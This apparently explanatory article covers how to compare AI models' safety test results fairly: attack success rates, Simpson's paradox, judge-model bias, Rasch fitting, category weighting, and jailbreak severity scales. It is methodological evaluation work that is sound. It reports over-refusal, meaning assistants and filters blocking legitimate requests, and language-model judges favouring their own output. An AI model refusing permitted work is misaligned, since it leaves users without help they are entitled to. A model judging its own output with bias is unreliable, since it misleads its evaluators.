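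Different mixes of objectives can even reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A fails on 2% of malware objectives and 20% of misinformation objectives, and model C is worse on both, at 3% and 25%. If misinformation makes up 80% of A's test and malware makes up 80% of C's, A's overall failure rate is 16.4% and C's is 7.4%, so C looks more than twice as safe. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, can easily happen when a software fault or a limited budget leaves some models with an incomplete set of tests.

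A model can also be compared with itself. In MLCommons's 2025 draft results, 35 of 39 text models got lower grades under jailbreaks than on plain requests. Differences between models can't explain those drops, and the underlying requests were the same. But subtracting a plain-request baseline doesn't make categories equally difficult, because some requests may be easier to disguise than others.

A comparison can be unfair even when the same judge scores both models, because the judge may treat their answers differently. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook a safe habit of Claude 2.1 for harmful behaviour, an error they rarely made with other models. They also cite evidence that language models used as judges tend to favour their own output. If GPT-6 Astra judged a comparison between itself and Gemini 4 Neon, readers would have good reason to want scores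 from another judge as well.

Evaluators can use judge models from several companies and report the results from each one. If model A looks safer than model B under every judge, the difference is probably not due to one judge's quirks. If the ranking depends on the judge, the test hasn't established which model is safer. People should also label a sample of responses from each model, since the judges may all make the same mistakes.

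Researchers who keep every response can check a comparison later. Chouldechova and colleagues found that problems with a comparison often can't be corrected afterwards unless the researchers recorded very detailed data. They had to run new experiments for their own paper because the existing records weren't good enough.

### Separating hard objectives from weak models

A logistic model can help when some objectives are harder than others. Researchers in educational testing use this kind of model, called a Rasch model, to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. For a misuse test, it gives the probability that an assistant resists an attack:

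*p* = σ(θ − *z*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*x*))

θ is the assistant's robustness and *z* is the difficulty of resisting the attack on that objective (not the 1.96 in the Wilson formula). If θ equals *z*, the assistant has a 50% chance of resisting. Software estimates both sets of values together by finding the ones that best fit the recorded ones and zeros. Adding the same number to every θ and every *z* changes nothing, so only the differences have any meaning.

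In this example, assistant A has θ = 3 and assistant B has θ = 1. The table gives each assistant's attack success rate, 1 − *p*, for two objectives.

| | Easier to resist (*z* = 0) | Harder to resist (*z* = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant A (θ = 3) | 5% | 27% |
| Assistant B (θ = 1) | 27% | 73% |

If an evaluator tested A only on harder objectives and B only on easier ones, both would have a success rate of 27%, although A is far more robust. The logistic model can correct for this if the tests overlap enough, for example by including a set of objectives that both assistants received. Without any overlap, the model can't separate an assistant's robustness from the difficulty of its objectives.

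Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page shows this formula fitted to real safety results. XSTest pairs harmless prompts that sound dangerous with similar prompts that really are unsafe. The lab collected 36,450 responses from 81 models to 450 prompts, fitted the formula to 80% of them and used it to predict whether the rest were correct. The AUC was 0.899 on the remaining 20%, compared with 0.924 on the responses used for fitting. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct response gets a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would give 0.5.

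That is a good fit, but the lab held back only individual responses, so the formula had normally already been fitted to other responses from the same model and to the same prompt. The result doesn't show how well the formula would predict results for a new model or a new prompt.

XSTest also strains the assumption that one number can describe how a model behaves. A more cautious model should do better on the unsafe prompts and worse on the harmless ones, so the same θ may not suit both. Misuse tests have a similar problem when models have different weak categories. An extra term can allow for it:

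*p* = σ(θ + δ − *z*)

Here δ is an assistant's extra robustness in one category, compared with its own general level and with the other assistants. The δ values average zero across assistants within each category, and across categories for each assistant. A clearly negative δ for A on malware and a clearly positive one for B would support the claim that their weak categories differ.

The formula still can't show that assistants in general are weak on malware. If every assistant often fails on malware objectives, the fit treats those objectives as difficult, but poor protection across the whole industry would produce the same ones and zeros. To separate the two explanations, an evaluator needs outside evidence about the objectives, such as a representative sample of real requests or expert ratings of how openly harmful each objective is.

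The formula also treats every objective as equally good at separating robust assistants from weak ones, responses as independent once θ and *z* are fixed, and the judge's verdicts as correct. Near-copies of the same request break the independence assumption. If an assistant has no failures, its best-fitting θ is infinite, so researchers usually add an assumption that keeps the estimates within a reasonable range. For the safest models, that added assumption may affect the ranking as much as the data do.

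### Overall scores depend on the mix

The overall ranking of two models can depend on how much weight each harm category gets. Suppose model A has an attack success rate of 2% on malware and 20% on misinformation, while model B has 10% on both. If the two categories count equally, B has the lower average rate, at 10% to A's 11%. If malware counts twice as much as misinformation, A's average falls to 8% and B's stays at 10%.

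| Malware's share of the objectives | Model A overall | Model B overall |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5.6% | 10% |
| 50% | 11% | 10% |
| 20% | 16.4% | 10% |

A looks safer than B only when malware makes up more than about 56% of the objectives, so giving both categories equal weight favours B. A company that runs a coding tool has good reason to prefer A, while a social network may prefer B.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research non-profit, runs six tests of risky behaviour on each model and averages the results, weighted equally, into a Risk Index from 0 to 100. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes its dashboard as providing "apples-to-apples comparisons" because CAIS runs the same evaluations on every model. This removes differences in how models are tested, but a ranking based on an average still depends on which tests are included and how they are weighted.

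In XSafeAI's *A Safety Report*, GPT-5.2 has an average safe rate of 91.59% and Gemini 3 Pro has 88.06%. Most models in the report did well on tests of refusal, but Qwen3-VL scored only 45% on a test of social bias. A developer worried about malware would learn little from an average that includes that bias score. Separate results let readers apply their own weights, and if one model is safer in every category, they don't need to agree on the weights.

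### Refusals of harmless requests

A comparison based only on attack success rates leaves out over-refusal, the main side effect of making an assistant more cautious. An assistant with a lower attack success rate may still be a poor choice if it refuses too many legitimate requests.

Companies can choose how much over-refusal to accept. Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of harmless and low-risk requests that its cyber filters block to avoid missing dangerous ones. It made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for previous models. A lower cyber success rate for Fable 5 may therefore partly reflect more blocking in general. Someone who uses an assistant to defend a network would also want to know how many ordinary requests it blocked.

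Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents a Safety Index that counts both kinds of mistake. The company, which tests and ranks AI models, launched the index on December 1 with a chart covering 56 models. The index combines versions of four public evaluations with a new one that tests whether refusals hold up under common jailbreak techniques. The four are CyberSecEval-AA, Iris Safety-AA, OR-Bench-AA and one based on FORTRESS, by Knight and colleagues.

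The index averages the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, giving more weight to refusals. That weight can determine which model scores highest. The invented example below uses a simple weighted average.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Score with 2/3 weight on refusal | Score with 9/10 weight on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
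| Model A | 99% | 60% | 86.0 | 95.1 |
| Model B | 90% | 95% | 91.7 | 90.5 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 66.7 | 90.0 |

When refusal gets nine-tenths of the weight, a useless model scores almost as well as model B. Readers can avoid this problem by comparing the two rates separately. If one model refuses more harmful requests and answers more harmless ones than another, it scores higher under any weighting.

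Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, where filters may be running. It runs open-weight models on its own computers without added filters. This is a fair comparison of what a motivated attacker could use. It would be less fair for the purposes of a company that plans to add its own filters to an open-weight model.

The index leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context. Artificial Analysis plans to add such areas later. Misinformation is also missing from the example harms in the index's taxonomy. Starting with harms that almost everyone condemns makes the scores easier to defend, but a high score is no evidence that a model will refuse to profile someone's ex-wife or write manipulative messages to a lonely pensioner.

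### Weighing unequal harms

An attack success rate counts a crude insult and working ransomware as one success each. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, has proposed grading jailbreaks by severity. According to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the November proposal resembles CVSS, a standard system for rating the severity of software flaws. The proposal grades jailbreaks on what they let an attacker do, how widely they work and how easy they are to deploy.

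Those criteria closely match three of the four in a draft that Anthropic published that summer for cyber jailbreaks. Anthropic's scale runs from CJS-0, which is merely informational, to CJS-4, which is critical. It adds up scores for four things:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- **Breadth:** how many targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
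- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak gets CJS-0 and the scoring stops. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if a narrow, unreliable technique reveals a serious new flaw in widely used software.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw at that time, so a jailbreak that let a model find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak today would get CJS-0, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Ratings from different years are therefore hard to compare. A model's rating can also improve because a competitor releases a tool that does the same thing, even if the model's safeguards haven't changed.

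Severity ratings could make comparisons more useful, but someone still has to decide how much each level counts, and that choice can change which model has the higher total. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. Suppose testers find ten CJS-1 jailbreaks in model A and one CJS-3 jailbreak in model B. If each level counts three times as much as the one below, A's total is 10 and B's is 9. If each level counts five times as much, A's total is still 10 but B's is 25.

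The scale covers only cyber misuse, and its approach wouldn't transfer easily to misinformation or phishing. Almost any model can write a fake news story, so a jailbreak that produced one would add little capability and might get the lowest rating, even though a thousand such stories could do real damage. A jailbreak scale can't be used to compare that damage with the damage from malware, which requires a separate judgement about harm.

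A rough judgement of relative harm is sometimes enough to choose between models. In the earlier example, with equal numbers of malware and misinformation objectives, model A is the better choice if a malware success does more than 1.25 times as much harm as a misinformation success. Someone who is confident that a malware success is at least twice as harmful can therefore choose A without a precise figure.

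It also matters who assigns the ratings. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave reports that AI companies listen to outside testers but dispute how severe the testers' findings are and set their own timetables for fixes. OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete ways to report jailbreaks. A shared scale would give both sides the same criteria, though they could still disagree about the scores. For now, the number of jailbreaks reported per company is a poor measure of safety, because a company that invites reports will probably receive more.

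### Evidence for common claims

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Attacks succeeded less often on A than on B in this test | The number of successes and attempts for each model, and how the evaluator counted them |
| A is safer than B against a certain kind of attacker | The same representative objectives and attack budget for both; a judge checked on both models' responses; a confidence interval for the difference |
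| A is safer than B overall | A lower rate for A in every category, or category weights that suit the intended use |
| A is weaker on malware than on privacy | Representative samples of both kinds of request; the same attack budget; comparable standards for success; a judge checked separately on each category |
| A and B have different weak categories | The same objectives and attacks for both models within each category; enough objectives to rule out chance; similar results under several judges |
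| A is the weakest of many models in a category | A correction for the number of comparisons, or a second test on new objectives |
| A is better than B at telling harmful requests from harmless ones | Results on harmful requests and on similar harmless ones, reported separately |
| A's failures are more dangerous than B's | Severity ratings made by the same people at about the same time, along with how often each failure occurs |
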